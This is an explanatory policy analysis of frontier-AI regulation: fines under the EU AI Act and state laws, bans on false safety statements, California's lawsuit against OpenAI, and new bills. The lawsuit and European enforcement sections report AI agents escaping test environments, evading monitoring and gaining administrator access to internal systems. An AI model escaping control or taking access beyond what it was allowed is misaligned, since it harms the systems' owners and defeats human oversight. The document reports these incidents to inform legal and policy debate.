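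On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak's account, reported by the Associated Press, the company objected to the form of communication with METR, an outside evaluator. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job.

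The public facts do not show which side is right. But an employee fired for telling METR about a danger might not be protected, because the list of protected recipients does not clearly include METR. Legislators could add evaluators engaged by the developer to the list, while still letting companies set rules for handling dangerous technical details. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, even staff who were never in any dispute could be less willing to disagree openly.

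### What a breach can cost

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's size, while the states set fixed maximums. The table compares the maximum fines for a company just above the states' revenue threshold and a hypothetical one with $20 billion in revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Roughly 3% | 3% |
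| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the smaller company earns in about 17 and a half hours and the larger one in 26 minutes. The larger company's maximum EU fine would be $600 million.

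A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. If the chance is one in four, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. The larger company earns about $55 million a day. If a new model would add a tenth to that, each day of delay costs $5.5 million in revenue, and the company would gain by skipping a week of promised tests even if it were certain to pay the $1 million fine. At the same one-in-four chance, the maximum EU fine has an expected cost of $150 million, more than the new model would add in 27 days.

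These are maximum fines, and a court or regulator may impose much less. A company can commit several violations at once. A finding against it could also help private plaintiffs, though Illinois does not let them sue under the frontier law itself. For a large developer, losing access to a market would probably be worse than any of these fines. The AI Office can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while the penalty section of the Illinois law allows only monetary penalties.

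### False statements about safety

New York and Illinois have adopted California's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the ban also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. A company could violate the ban by claiming to have tested the final version of a model for biological risk when it had tested only an earlier one, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

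The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects companies that make honest mistakes in a field where measurements are uncertain. It could also protect a company that adopts a convenient but plausible reading of its own framework. The Midas Project would say OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The bans do not cover most claims about ordinary faults, such as claims about how often a model misleads its users, because those faults rarely amount to catastrophic risk.

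A company can reduce its legal exposure by saying less. The required transparency reports limit how much it can leave out, but a short, cautious summary is safer for the company than a detailed one that might contain an error. The EU rule has a similar purpose and covers what developers tell regulators in private. The Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

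### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The complaint alleges OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its internal policies. It also alleges the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring.

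According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. In one attack, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The total is hard to interpret without fuller details, since a loss of control could mean anything from a brief, harmless connection to a serious break-in. But with so many incidents, waiting for victims to report them would probably reveal only some.

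OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would continue to share information with the attorney general's office. Other developers have disclosed escapes, so Pusateri may have a fair point about who should face a lawsuit, but this does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

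The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, even though two of the allegations, broken internal policies and misleading safety statements, resemble violations of that law.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the attorney general does not have to show a catastrophic risk or fit the breach into SB 53's definition of an incident. It also lets the state treat a violation of another law, which could include SB 53, as unfair competition. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a misleading statement made to many people can count as many violations. If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million.

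A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, such as the use of a clean river. The state seeks penalties and an injunction requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company more than any fine under SB 53. The state will have to persuade a court that unsafe experiments on private computers threaten a public right, which is a less familiar argument than one about river pollution.

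Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. In Europe, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If the Commission accepts that argument, it could not use its inspection powers or impose large fines during some of the most dangerous stages of development.

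### Bills that would change the system

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers, strengthen whistleblower protection, and require companies to address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The bill would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

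AB 1 would fix the main weakness in the Illinois audit, because the developer would no longer choose who checks its work. An evaluator inside the company could also notice a problem between annual reports. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports the bill but expects its technical faults to need correction. He notes that the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. Officials with the power to suspend training would need to be able to tell a real emergency from a false alarm, and a mistaken order could be very expensive.

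Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes further. It would require developers to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and reducing risk. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research, require a minimum for safety, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, although he writes that a year ago he would have feared clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. That concern remains reasonable, since developers may find it easy to relabel other work as safety, and using computing power for safety does not show that a model is safe.

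Congress could override much of this. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would block, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027, the Illinois audits might not begin in 2028 as planned. The act would be less likely to block California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every kind of business.

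Supporters of a federal law can reasonably argue that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than several. Illinois already lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency update its requirements and respond to emergencies, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. A federal law that copied SB 53 and blocked the states from adding to it would leave the country without mandatory audits for at least those three years.
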